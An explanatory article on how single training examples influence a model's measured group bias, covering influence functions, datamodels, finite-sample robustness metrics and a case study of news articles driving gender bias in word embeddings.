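# Why a few training examples can dominate a model's measured bias

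## What does it mean for one training example to influence a model's bias?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" or online comments into "toxic" and "harmless". A training procedure derives the classifier's rules from past cases, called training examples. Each example pairs a description of a case with the answer on record, called the label. The classifier may approve one group of people more often than another, or make more mistakes about one group. Such a difference is bias in a purely statistical sense, whether or not it is justified, and the training examples are an obvious place to look for its source.

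Data attribution is the study of how training data affects a model's behaviour. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which pieces of training data to trace it to, and how to measure each piece's contribution. Here the behaviour is a difference between groups, and the pieces are single examples. Their contributions are often uneven. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024), for instance, reports that across a variety of datasets a small number of examples often drives a disproportionate share of the errors on the group where a model does worst. How to interpret such a finding depends on how one measures the disparity and defines influence.

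### Training and the measures of disparity

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a list of numbers written θ. For each training example n, a loss function ℓₙ(θ) measures how badly the model's prediction misses the label. Training searches for the parameters θ̂ that make the mean loss over all N examples as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓₙ(θ)

This formula does not include groups. Any difference between them that training produces is a by-product, and we have to measure it afterwards, normally on validation data, which are cases kept out of training.

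The simplest measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of positive decisions. With Ŷ for the model's decision and S for the group, it is

M = | P(Ŷ = 1 given S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 given S = 0) |

If a bank's model approves 30% of men and 20% of women, the demographic parity gap is 0.10, whether or not the applicants would have repaid. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proposed a different criterion, equalised odds, which compares only people with the same true outcome. A perfectly accurate classifier satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity whenever the two groups' true rates differ.

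The equalised odds gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive decisions among people whose true outcome is positive, plus the same difference among people whose true outcome is negative. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) uses this sum. *DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses the same sum but calls it "equal accuracy". *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) halves the sum, so a gap of 0.12 in the other two papers would be 0.06 in *IFFair*. Numbers from different papers can be compared directly only if the papers define the gap the same way.

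Worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, is the usual measure for image classifiers. A model that correctly classifies 95% of 9,000 majority cases and 60% of 1,000 minority cases has a respectable average accuracy of 91.5% but a worst-group accuracy of 60%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports both average and worst-group accuracy for this reason.

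### Removing one example and training again

The most direct definition of influence is an experiment. Train on everything and measure the disparity M. Take out example n, train again from the start, and measure M again. Then

influence of n = M(all examples) − M(all examples except n)

Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's influence by retraining the model without it and subtracting the new disparity from the original one. Positive influence therefore means that removing the example lowers the disparity. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, subtract in the same order. Bhatt and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the examples they regard as harmful get negative scores.

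Bhatt and colleagues built a toy case that starts with four points at the corners of a square. The top two have negative labels and the bottom two have positive labels, while the left two belong to one group and the right two to the other. A fifth point, a negative from the left-hand group, lies further out at the top left. A simple classifier fitted to these five points got all of them right and showed no disparity. The researchers then added a sixth point at the top right, a positive from the left-hand group, so both its label and its group differed from those of the nearby points. The refitted classifier got five of the six points right, and the disparity rose from 0 to 1 on a scale with a maximum of 2. The added point had the most influence on the disparity, but the outlying fifth point, which the classifier had classified correctly, had the most influence on the loss. So an example can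 strongly affect accuracy but have little effect on bias, or the reverse.

Retraining without an example is hard to improve on as a definition of that example's influence, but it takes a lot of computation. Measuring the influence of every example in a dataset of N requires N + 1 trainings. Neural networks also add noise, because two trainings on identical data start from different random numbers, and their results can differ by more than the effect of removing one example.

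Thresholds cause another difficulty. Suppose a model approves everyone whose predicted probability of repaying exceeds 0.5. Removing one training example might move an applicant from 0.620 to 0.619, which doesn't change the decision. Almost all small changes like this leave the measured gap the same, but it jumps when an applicant crosses the threshold. Its slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so methods that rely on derivatives can't use it. As Wang, Wang and Liu (2022) note in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, researchers commonly replace it with a smooth approximation.

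Sattigeri and colleagues average the model's raw outputs in each group instead of counting its yes-or-no decisions. Yao and Liu average the logit, the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper or lower limit. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) finds that the difference between the stand-in and the real demographic parity gap tends to be larger for unbounded stand-ins. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) gives a guarantee for symmetric stand-ins bounded between 0 and 1. If every individual value lies within γ of 0 or 1, and the stand-in gap is at most ε, then the real gap on those data is at most ε + γ. With γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the real gap cannot exceed 0.07. The guarantee is weak for a model whose predictions cluster in the middle, because γ is then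 large.

### From retraining to a formula

Once the disparity is smooth, influence functions can replace most of the retraining. An influence function is a formula that uses gradients and curvature to estimate the effect of removing an example. Koh and Liang (2017) applied this technique from robust statistics to modern machine learning models in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The derivation has three steps.

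Start by giving every example a weight wₙ in the loss:

L(θ, w) = (1/N) Σₙ wₙ ℓₙ(θ)

When all weights are 1, this is ordinary training. Setting one weight to 0 deletes that example, and values in between make it count for less. Deletion therefore lowers the weight all the way from 1 to 0, while a derivative taken at 1 describes the effect of the first small decrease.

Next comes the change in the parameters. At the minimum θ̂, the gradients of all the individual losses cancel out. Call the gradient of example n's loss at that point gₙ. Changing its weight by a small amount δ adds (δ/N)gₙ to the total gradient and upsets the balance, so the parameters have to move until the total is zero again. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the mean loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A move of Δθ changes the gradient by HΔθ.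 Setting HΔθ = −(δ/N)gₙ and dividing by δ gives

dθ̂/dwₙ = −(1/N) H⁻¹ gₙ

The last step is the chain rule. If ∇M is the gradient of the disparity with respect to the parameters, then

Iₙ = dM/dwₙ = −(1/N) ∇Mᵀ H⁻¹ gₙ

Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the disparity falls by roughly Iₙ. The sign agrees with the leave-one-out definition.

The gradient gₙ describes how strongly, and in which direction, the example pushes the parameters, and it is large when the model predicts the example badly. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions that few other examples constrain. The gradient ∇M then picks out the part of that change that affects the gap. A badly predicted example may therefore have no influence on the gap if it shifts both groups by the same amount.

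Deng and colleagues include the factor 1/N in their derivation, while Sattigeri and colleagues leave it out. The ranking of examples is the same either way, but a score estimates the actual change in the gap only if the factor is included. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, a score of 2 computed without the factor corresponds to an estimated change of 0.0002.

The formula takes little compute because the product H⁻¹∇M is the same for every example. Sattigeri and colleagues approximate it once, without forming the full Hessian, and then need only one dot product per example. Wang and colleagues don't use the Hessian. They estimate the effect of removing an example by undoing one small step of gradient descent on it.

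An influence score describes how the gap would change if one training example were removed and the rest stayed. Since the gradients gₙ cancel out at the minimum, the influences of all training examples add up to zero, so the scores can't be read as the share of the gap that each example "caused".

All this assumes that the loss is smooth, that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Large neural networks fit these assumptions poorly, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples.

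### Datamodels

The other main method returns to retraining, but uses each run to learn about many examples at once. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures. For each test image, they recorded which training images each classifier had used and what it output. They then fitted a datamodel, a function that predicts the output from the list of included training images alone, without using their contents. Their datamodel was linear, meaning that it gives each training image a weight and predicts the output by adding the weights of the included images. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them towards zero. On new random halves, the predicted and actual average outputs had a correlation above 0.99.

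Ilyas and colleagues predicted the network's margin on the test image, which is its score for the right category minus its highest score for a wrong one. They decided against predicting whether the network classifies the image correctly, a 0 or a 1, because that threshold discards the network's confidence and because linear regression handles two-valued outcomes poorly.

Averaging datamodel weights over a group's test cases gives a linear datamodel for the whole group, which extends the method from single predictions to group metrics. D3M, for example, applies datamodels to worst-group accuracy. The method needs no Hessian, and it averages over the randomness of training instead of describing one particular network, but it requires training many models. Deng and colleagues add that a linear function may oversimplify how examples combine. A datamodel weight also differs slightly from a leave-one-out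 effect because it estimates an example's average contribution when a random half of the data is missing, and an example usually has more influence in a smaller training set.

### Two groups and ten thousand records

A simple example shows how the definitions fit together. A training set has 9,000 records from a majority group, 2,700 of them positive, and 1,000 from a minority group, 200 of them positive. The model has only two parameters, one predicted rate for each group. Training sets each parameter to that group's positive rate in the records, which is 0.30 for the majority and 0.20 for the minority, so the gap is 0.10.

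The figure of 0.10 is the smooth version of the demographic parity gap, which compares the two groups' average predicted probabilities. It is also the gap in approval rates we would expect if each person were approved at random with their predicted probability. With a cut-off at 0.5, the model would refuse everyone in both groups, so the gap in decisions would be zero.

Now apply the formula to one minority negative. Let the loss be half the squared difference between prediction and label (the logarithmic loss leads to the same scores). The example's gradient is then the prediction minus the label, 0.20 − 0 = 0.20, and it concerns only the minority's parameter. The Hessian entry for that parameter is the minority's share of the data, 0.1, so dividing by it gives 2. Raising the minority's rate narrows the gap, so ∇M has a −1 in this place. The influence is −(1/10,000) × (−1) × 2 = 0.0002.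 The other three kinds of record work the same way:

| Record removed | Number of such records | Estimated influence | Actual change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority positive | 200 | −0.0008 | rises by 0.0008 |
| Minority negative | 800 | +0.0002 | falls by 0.0002 |
| Majority positive | 2,700 | +0.00008 | falls by 0.00008 |
| Majority negative | 6,300 | −0.00003 | rises by 0.00003 |

The estimate is nearly exact for a single removal. Removing one minority negative leaves 200 positives among 999 records, an exact change of 0.0002002. A datamodel fitted on random halves of the data would give weights about twice as large, because each group would be half the size. The scores also cancel within each group, as they should. The 800 minority negatives add up to +0.16 and the 200 minority positives to −0.16, while the majority's two sums are +0.21 and −0.21. Total positive influence is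 therefore 0.37, almost four times the gap.

In this model every score is the distance between a record's label and its group's rate, divided by the size of the group. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) derive the same dependence on group size for more general models by splitting the Hessian into one part for each group. They were concerned with privacy, because if a record from a small group shifts the model more, an attacker can more easily detect that it was in the training data. Their result is approximate and requires that the groups barely interact in the model, but it holds exactly here because the groups do not interact at all.

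Closing the gap requires removing 334 minority negatives, which leaves 200 positives among 666 records, a rate just above 0.30. The linear estimate, 0.10 divided by 0.0002, is 500. Removing that many would raise the minority's rate to 0.40 and create a gap of 0.10 in the opposite direction. Removing majority positives instead would take 1,125 records, compared with a linear estimate of 1,286.

The estimates are too high in both cases because each removal shrinks the group, so the next one moves the rate further. Removing the first minority negative shifts the gap by 0.0002, and removing the 334th shifts it by 0.00045. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that, in general, removing a set of examples is a finite change, but the standard influence function approximates it with a straight line from the starting point. Adding up individual scores ignores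 how each removal changes the effect of the others.

The 334 records are 3.3% of the training set, and none of them is unusual. The 10,000 training records have only four distinct scores. All 800 minority negatives have the same score, so any 334 of them would work equally well.

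## Must influence be long-tailed for a few examples to decide the outcome?

A few examples can decide the outcome even if influence scores are not long-tailed. Scores are long-tailed when most lie near zero and a few are far larger than a normal distribution would produce. Whether removing a small share of the examples erases the group disparity depends on how large the scores are relative to the gap, not relative to one another. Long-tailed scores and a disparity that a few removals can erase are often claimed together, but either can occur without the other. In the two-group example, removing 3.3% of the records closed the gap although no record had an unusual score.

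### Measuring concentration

The most direct measure is concentration, the share of total positive influence that comes from the top few examples. To judge whether a share is large, we can compare it with what the top 1% of all examples would account for under some familiar distributions. If the scores are symmetric around zero, half of them are positive, so the top 1% of all examples are the top 2% of the positive ones. If all positive scores were equal, these examples would account for 2% of the positive influence.

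If influence scores are normally distributed around zero, the top 1% of examples (the top 2% of positive scores) hold about 7% of the positive influence. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and tails that fall off exponentially, gives 0.02 × (1 + ln 50), or about 10%. In a power law, the proportion of scores above a level x is proportional to 1/xᵃ, where a is the tail exponent. If all the positive scores follow a power law, the top 2% of them hold 0.02^(1 − 1/a) of the total, or about 27% when a = 1.5. A measured share of 7% is therefore not evidence of a long tail, but a share of 27% is.

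The tail exponent measures concentration, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. Doubling a threshold leaves one eighth as many scores above it if the exponent is 3, and more than a third as many if it is 1.5. The variance is infinite if the exponent is 2 or below, and the mean is also infinite if it is 1 or below. Normal and Laplace tails shrink faster than any power law, so they have no finite exponent.

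Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, use the exponent to work out how much influence the most influential set should have by chance in a linear regression. For a set of fixed size, this depends on whether the input variable or the prediction errors have the heavier tail. If either tail follows a power law, the maximum influence does too, and very large values remain plausible. Very large values become exponentially rare if neither tail follows a power law, or if the set grows with the data while shrinking as a share of them. In the Boston Housing data, a standard benchmark with 506 observations, they estimated an exponent of about 3.4, which they attributed to the heavy tail of the crime variable. Removing six observations made the effect of crime on house values statistically insignificant.

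The third measure, the smallest set of examples whose removal closes the gap, depends on the size of the gap, unlike the share and the exponent. Suppose the positive scores add up to 0.4. If they are normally distributed, the top 1% of examples account for about 0.027, enough to erase a gap of 0.02. If they follow the power law with exponent 1.5, the top 1% account for about 0.11, and removing them leaves nearly two thirds of a gap of 0.30. With these gaps, 1% of the examples can decide the outcome only when the scores are normal, even though the long-tailed scores are four times as concentrated.

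Real data show the same separation. Konrad and Kuschnig built a test of whether a set's influence is excessive, meaning larger than random sampling would explain. They divide the rest of the sample into blocks, find the maximum influence in each block, fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and compare the set with it. In Adult Income, a census dataset with 32,561 records, removing the most influential 325 records (1%) lowered the coefficient for being male by about two thirds, from 0.062 to 0.021. The influence of these records was not excessive by their test.

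In the Law School data, removing 17 of 20,800 records roughly halved the coefficient for one racial category, from −0.041 to −0.022, and the test flagged this change as excessive. Removing a different set of 77 records reversed the sign, to +0.112, but the test did not flag this larger change. These regression coefficients hold other variables constant and do not measure gaps in a classifier's decisions. The test is also deliberately conservative, so a set it doesn't flag may still be unusual.

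### Noise times shape

Finding the exact smallest set of examples that decides the outcome is feasible only for tiny datasets, because larger ones have too many possible sets to check. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) developed an approximation for economics research, where the concern was that a handful of households might determine a study's conclusion. They calculate an influence score for every example, sort the scores and add up the largest ones.

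The approximate maximum influence perturbation is the largest change that the influence scores predict from removing at most a fraction α of the data. For a group disparity, it is the sum of the αN largest scores, excluding any negative ones. Repeating the analysis once without the selected examples gives the actual change from removing them. This is a lower bound on the true maximum, since removing a different set might produce a larger change.

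Broderick and colleagues split the predicted change into two factors:

predicted change = σ × T(α)

The noise σ is the typical size of a score, scaled up by the number of examples. With Iₙ for the influence of example n, it is

σ = √(N Σₙ Iₙ²)

In standard statistical models, σ/√N is the standard error of the estimate, the usual measure of how much it would vary between random samples. The shape T(α) is the sum of the αN largest positive scores divided by σ. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies the noise by ten but doesn't change the shape, so the shape depends only on the form of the distribution.

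As a definition, this split is pure bookkeeping. It becomes useful because the shape has a limit:

0 ≤ T(α) ≤ √(α(1 − α))

To see why, we can rescale the scores so that their mean square is 1. Their mean is 0 because influence scores add up to zero. If the removed fraction α of the examples has an average score of m, the remaining examples must average −αm/(1 − α). The mean square of all the scores is smallest when every example in each set has that set's average score, and it then equals αm²/(1 − α). This cannot exceed 1, so m is at most √((1 − α)/α). The shape is αm, so it is at most √(α(1 − α)).

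At α = 0.01 the maximum shape is 0.0995. Broderick and colleagues also simulated scores from common distributions and found a shape of 0.0266 for the normal and 0.0022 for the Cauchy, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. But heavier tails can also raise the shape. Direct calculation gives 0.0347 for the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. The table adds some power laws, calculated in the same way for very large samples.

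| Distribution of scores | Share of positive influence held by the top 1% | Shape at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal and opposite values | 2% | 0.0100 |
| Normal | 7% | 0.0266 |
| Laplace | 10% | 0.0347 |
| Power law, exponent 2.5 | 10% | 0.0356 |
| Power law, exponent 2.1 | 13% | 0.0268 |
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | 27% | approaches 0 as the data grow |
| Top 1% all equal, the rest all equal | 100% | 0.0995 |

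Moderately heavy tails raise the shape because they move influence into the top 1%. Extremely heavy tails lower it because the noise depends on squared scores. One very large score increases the noise proportionally more than it increases the sum of the top scores, so the ratio of the sum to the noise falls. The shape is largest when the top 1% hold all the positive influence and share it equally.

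A dataset with outliers can be sensitive to a few examples even when its shape is low, because outliers raise the noise and the predicted change is shape times noise. For example, the Mexican microcredit trial that Broderick and colleagues reanalysed covered about 16,500 households and estimated that access to small loans changed business profits by −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. One household had a score of 4.95. Removing it changed the estimate to +0.40 and cut the standard error to 3.19. By these figures, that household accounted for about 70% of the squared noise.

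### Why the ratio of gap to noise matters most

Removing a fraction α is predicted to close the gap when

gap / σ ≤ T(α)

For the normal and Laplace distributions and the two milder power laws in the table, the shape at 1% is between about 0.027 and 0.036. But the noise can be any positive number, and gaps also vary widely. Broderick and colleagues conclude that the ratio on the left, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio, mostly determines whether removing a small share of the data can reverse a result.

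The ratio also gives a quick estimate of how much data you would have to remove. The middle column below assumes normally distributed scores, which have no long tail. The last column uses the limit on the shape, which no distribution can exceed.

| Gap divided by noise | Fraction to remove if scores are normal | Smallest possible fraction under any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33% | 0.01% |
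| 0.05 | 2.1% | 0.25% |
| 0.10 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.20 | 12% | 4.2% |

The earlier two-group model, now with both rates near one half, illustrates these ratios. With groups of equal size, the noise is about 1, so a gap of 0.05 has a ratio of 0.05. If the minority makes up 10% of the data, the noise rises to about 1.7 and the ratio falls to 0.03. If it makes up 1%, the noise is about 5 and the ratio is 0.01.

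In the microcredit trial, the ratio was only 0.006. This uses the noise figure of 757.8 from *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Giordano, Meager and Broderick, 2022), slides for a talk on the paper of the same name. It isn't surprising that such a weak result reversed easily.

The Oregon Medicaid experiment is a stronger test because its results were statistically clear. The state allocated places in its public health insurance programme by lottery, and researchers compared the health of winners and losers. Broderick and colleagues found that removing 275 people, 1.2% of the sample, reversed the estimated effect on the chance of reporting good health. Removing 73 people, or 0.33%, reversed the estimated effect on the number of days when poor health did not limit normal activities. The published standard errors imply ratios of roughly 0.034 and 0.016. If the influence scores were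 normally distributed, these reversals would have required removing about 1.3% and 0.55% of the sample. A long tail therefore adds almost nothing to the explanation of the first reversal, though it may have contributed to the second.

### More data and cleaner data

Collecting more data does not remove this sensitivity. Each example's score typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but a fixed fraction α of the data contains αN examples, so their combined influence stays about the same. If the scores have finite variance, both the noise and the shape converge to constants as N grows. The standard error is the noise divided by √N, so it goes to zero.

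A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when its ratio exceeds 1.96/√N. If scores are normally distributed, it survives the removal of the most influential 1% of examples when its ratio exceeds 0.0266. The first threshold drops below the second at about 5,400 examples. Above that size, removing the most influential 1% can erase a statistically significant gap. With a million examples, it does so whenever the ratio is between 0.002 and 0.0266.

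Whether a long tail is necessary depends on whether "a few" means a small fraction of the dataset or a small number of examples, since 1% of a million examples is still 10,000. The limit on the shape implies that removing k examples can change the predicted gap by at most about √k standard errors. Erasing a gap of ten standard errors therefore requires removing at least 100 examples, and erasing a gap of 100 standard errors requires removing at least 10,000. Getting close to these minimums requires very uneven scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the dataset.

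When a dataset grows from 10,000 to a million examples, the largest single score shrinks by a factor of about 80 if the scores are normal, but only about 5 if they follow a power law with exponent 1.5. So a small percentage of examples can decide the outcome even if the scores aren't long-tailed. In a large dataset, a handful of examples can do so only if the gap is within a few standard errors of zero, and even then the scores usually have to be long-tailed.

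A few examples can decide the outcome even when the data isn't faulty. Broderick and colleagues simulated 5,000 data points from a linear model that was exactly correct, with normally distributed inputs and errors and no outliers. Whether removing less than 1% of the points could reverse the sign of the effect depended on the noise, defined as the ratio of error variation to input variation. The most influential points combined a large error with an extreme input, and a normal sample always contains some.

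Removing outliers does not guarantee a robust result either. A study of cash transfers in Mexico discarded the largest consumption values among households that were not poor because of concern about their influence. Broderick and colleagues found that the results for these households were still much more sensitive than those for poor households, whose data had not been trimmed. An influential example may be a recording error, but a high influence score alone is no reason to suspect one.

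### How far this carries over to classifiers

Broderick and colleagues proved their results for estimates that solve a smooth equation in which the examples' contributions sum to zero. Logistic regression, a standard classifier that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, fits this description well. Each example contributes the gradient of its own loss, and these gradients sum to zero where the total loss is at its minimum. Sattigeri and colleagues need much the same conditions to score each example's influence on a gap between groups.

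Later work supports the extension. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, adapted the method to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. They also allowed for model settings that depend on the data, which matters for classifiers because developers often tune such settings on the same data. When they compared gene activity in healthy and diseased cells, removing less than 1% of the cells could reverse the results for thousands of genes.

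*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a form of logistic regression that ranks chatbots from people's votes between pairs of answers. In historical data from Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model. In those two votes, a version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Changing the top model in MT-bench, a smaller dataset with carefully designed questions and expert judges, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The larger dataset was far more fragile, which makes sense if the gap between its leading models was small compared with the noise. By the √k rule, removing two votes could reverse only a lead of about 1.4 standard errors or less.

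This approach works less well for decisions with a cut-off, because closing the gap in a smooth approximation may not close the actual gap. Shiffman and colleagues had the same problem with a ranking of gene groups, which has no useful derivative. They used the scores for individual genes to find promising cells to remove. Searching this way and then recounting the decisions would also work for classifiers.

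The demographic parity gap is an absolute value, which is not differentiable at zero. It is safer to calculate influence scores for the signed difference between the groups and stop when that difference reaches zero.

Researchers usually measure a classifier's gap on a fixed validation set, so the scores describe only how the gap responds to the training data. Dividing the noise by √N therefore gives only the uncertainty from the training sample. It leaves out the uncertainty from measuring the gap on a limited number of validation cases, and that uncertainty can be large for a small group.

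Neural networks fit the theory least well. Developers also tend to use larger networks when they have more data, but the argument that noise settles to a constant assumes a fixed set of parameters. If training stops before the gradients cancel, the scores need not add up to zero, but this is a minor problem because the limit on the shape then becomes √α, which is 0.1 instead of 0.0995 when α is 1%.

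The split into noise and shape is arithmetic that works for any list of scores, so it still holds for a neural network. The share, the shape and the predicted smallest set can all be calculated from the network's scores. But σ/√N may no longer be a standard error, and removing the predicted set may not close the gap. Even for simple regressions, the guarantee covers only small removals. In the simulation by Broderick and colleagues, the approximation was very good up to about 2.5% of the data. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), which studies how such approximations fail, uses 1% as its default.

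## How few documents produced the gender bias in word embeddings?

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) reported that removing 1,000 of 1.4 million New York Times articles, about 0.07%, was enough to reverse the gender bias of word embeddings trained on them. They predicted which articles mattered, then retrained without those articles and found the predictions nearly right. Later work has raised more doubts about the measure of bias they used than about the predictions.

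### Word vectors and an association test

The model is a word embedding, which assigns each word a vector (a list of numbers) so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. It doesn't make decisions about people. Each training example is a whole document without labels.

Brunet and colleagues used a popular embedding method called GloVe. It first counts how often each word j occurs near each word i, here within eight words. Call this count Xᵢⱼ. It then looks for the vectors that minimise the loss

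J = Σᵢ Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ·uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the vector of word i, uⱼ is a second vector that represents word j when it appears as a neighbour, and bᵢ and cⱼ are constants. Training therefore pushes the product of the two vectors towards the logarithm of the count. The weight f rises with the count and stays at 1 for counts of 100 or more, so rare pairs matter less.

To measure bias, the researchers used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It needs four lists of words. In the main experiment these were eight science words, eight arts words, eight male words and eight female words. The test compares words by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each science or arts word c, it calculates

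g(c) = mean similarity of c to the male words − mean similarity of c to the female words

The WEAT effect size is then

B = (mean of g over science words − mean of g over arts words) / standard deviation of g over both lists

A positive effect size means that the science words are closer to the male words than the arts words are. The effect size cannot exceed 2. This section uses it as the group disparity, although it measures associations between words, not decisions or errors. It averaged 1.14 over ten trainings on the New York Times articles, published between 1987 and 2007. It averaged 0.957 for 29,344 documents from Simple English Wikipedia.

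### Subtracting one document

Brunet and colleagues call a document's leave-one-out influence on the effect size its differential bias. Retraining the model once for each of 1.4 million articles was infeasible. An ordinary influence function was also impractical, because the New York Times model had about 86 million parameters and the Hessian would have had as many rows. The researchers therefore treated the neighbour vectors uⱼ and the constants as fixed. Each word's vector then depends only on its own row of counts, and the Hessian splits into a separate 200-by-200 block for each word.

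For each document, the method subtracts the document's co-occurrence counts from the totals, which gives new rows X̃ᵢ. It then updates the vectors of only those test words that occur in the document:

w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ [∇Jᵢ(X̃ᵢ) − ∇Jᵢ(Xᵢ)], with Hᵢ = Σⱼ 2 f(Xᵢⱼ) uⱼuⱼᵀ

where Jᵢ is word i's part of the loss. Finally, it recalculates the effect size from the updated vectors. The science–arts test has only 32 words, so each document requires at most 32 small updates.

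The researchers plotted the scores of all the New York Times articles in a histogram, with a logarithmic vertical axis because almost all the scores are close to zero and the tails would otherwise be invisible. The largest positive score was 0.38%, the predicted drop in bias from removing the obituary of the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand. The 25th-largest was 0.18%, less than half of that. If 1.4 million scores were normally distributed around zero, the 25th-largest would typically be more than 80% of the largest, so the tail is longer than a normal distribution's.

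Even so, no single article mattered much. The 25 largest scores add up to less than 6% of the bias.

### What retraining confirmed

The effect of a single article was too small to check. The effect size varied between trainings on identical articles with a standard deviation of 0.124, while removing the Strand obituary should lower it by about 0.004. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 6,500 trainings with the article and as many without it. Getting identical results from repeated trainings would have required both fixing the random starting numbers and running the software on a single processor thread, which was too slow.

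Brunet and colleagues therefore removed sets of documents. For each corpus and each of two tests, they built five sets from the documents whose removal was predicted to lower the bias most, and five from those whose removal was predicted to raise it most. The second test compared musical instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words, an association few people would object to. The sets ranged from 10 to 1,000 documents for Wikipedia and from 100 to 10,000 for the New York Times. The researchers trained five new embeddings without each set.

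Of these 40 targeted sets, 38 changed the bias significantly, and the two exceptions contained only ten documents each. Of 36 randomly chosen sets, only two did, about as many as would be expected by chance at the 5% level. The difference was largest for the New York Times, where removing 10,000 random articles never changed the bias significantly, but removing 1,000 targeted ones reversed it.

The predicted and actual effect sizes also agreed closely, with r² (the share of the variation that a straight line explains) between 0.986 and 0.997. But each r² value comes from only ten sets, all chosen from the extremes, and the larger sets contain the smaller ones. The predictions understated the change when the bias reversed. So retraining confirmed that the method finds groups of documents with a large joint effect and ranks those groups correctly, but it did not confirm the scores of individual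 articles.

A simpler method did much worse. Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) scores a pair of words by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict, and it requires no training. Brunet and colleagues used it to choose documents from Simple English Wikipedia, then compared the results with their own selection:

| Documents removed | Share of the corpus | Change in bias, chosen by PPMI | Change in bias, chosen by influence |
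|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | 0.1% | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | 0.3% | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | 1.0% | −67% | −187% |

A change beyond −100% means the bias reversed. About 100 documents selected by the PPMI method had roughly the same effect as 10 to 30 selected by influence scores. A researcher who looked for influential documents only by counting would conclude that the bias was much less concentrated.

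Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, 0.7% of the archive, also reduced the bias in word2vec, a different embedding method, lowering the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11. Accuracy on word analogies, such as "Madrid is to Spain as Paris is to France", did not change significantly.

### The part that rare words play

Brunet and colleagues read the 50 most influential New York Times articles and found that the effects of most made sense. Three of the five articles that increased the bias most were obituaries of male astronomers. The article that reduced it second most was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". A few effects were puzzling. For example, a Long Island events guide increased the bias even though it mentioned an astronomy evening held by a women's science group.

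But the researchers also noticed that astronomy came up often and that many of the articles contained the word "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in the science and female lists, respectively. Removing the targeted sets tended to shift rarer test words further relative to the others, and the logarithm of a word's frequency was strongly correlated with the size of its shift (r² = 0.828).

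The loss function uses the logarithm of each co-occurrence count, so removing a document has more effect on rare pairs of words. Suppose one document contains 5 of the co-occurrences between two words. If the pair occurs 10 times in the whole corpus, removing the document lowers the logarithm by 0.69. If the pair occurs 10,000 times, the logarithm falls by only 0.0005. A rare word also has fewer neighbours constraining its vector, so Hᵢ is smaller and its inverse is larger. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues, 2024) uses the inverse of essentially the same matrix to calculate how uncertain each GloVe vector is. It found that in a collection of twentieth-century American texts, the uncertainty falls steadily as words become more frequent.

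WEAT then magnifies the effect because it takes a plain average over each list, so "hers" counts as much as "her" or "she". Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) used the same gender lists in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* and found 5,706 occurrences of "hers" in English Wikipedia, compared with 3.7 million of "her". By their counts, "hers" makes up 0.07% of all occurrences of the eight female words but carries 12.5% of the weight. An article that shifts the vector for "hers" can therefore change the score even if it has almost no effect on how the model represents women in general.

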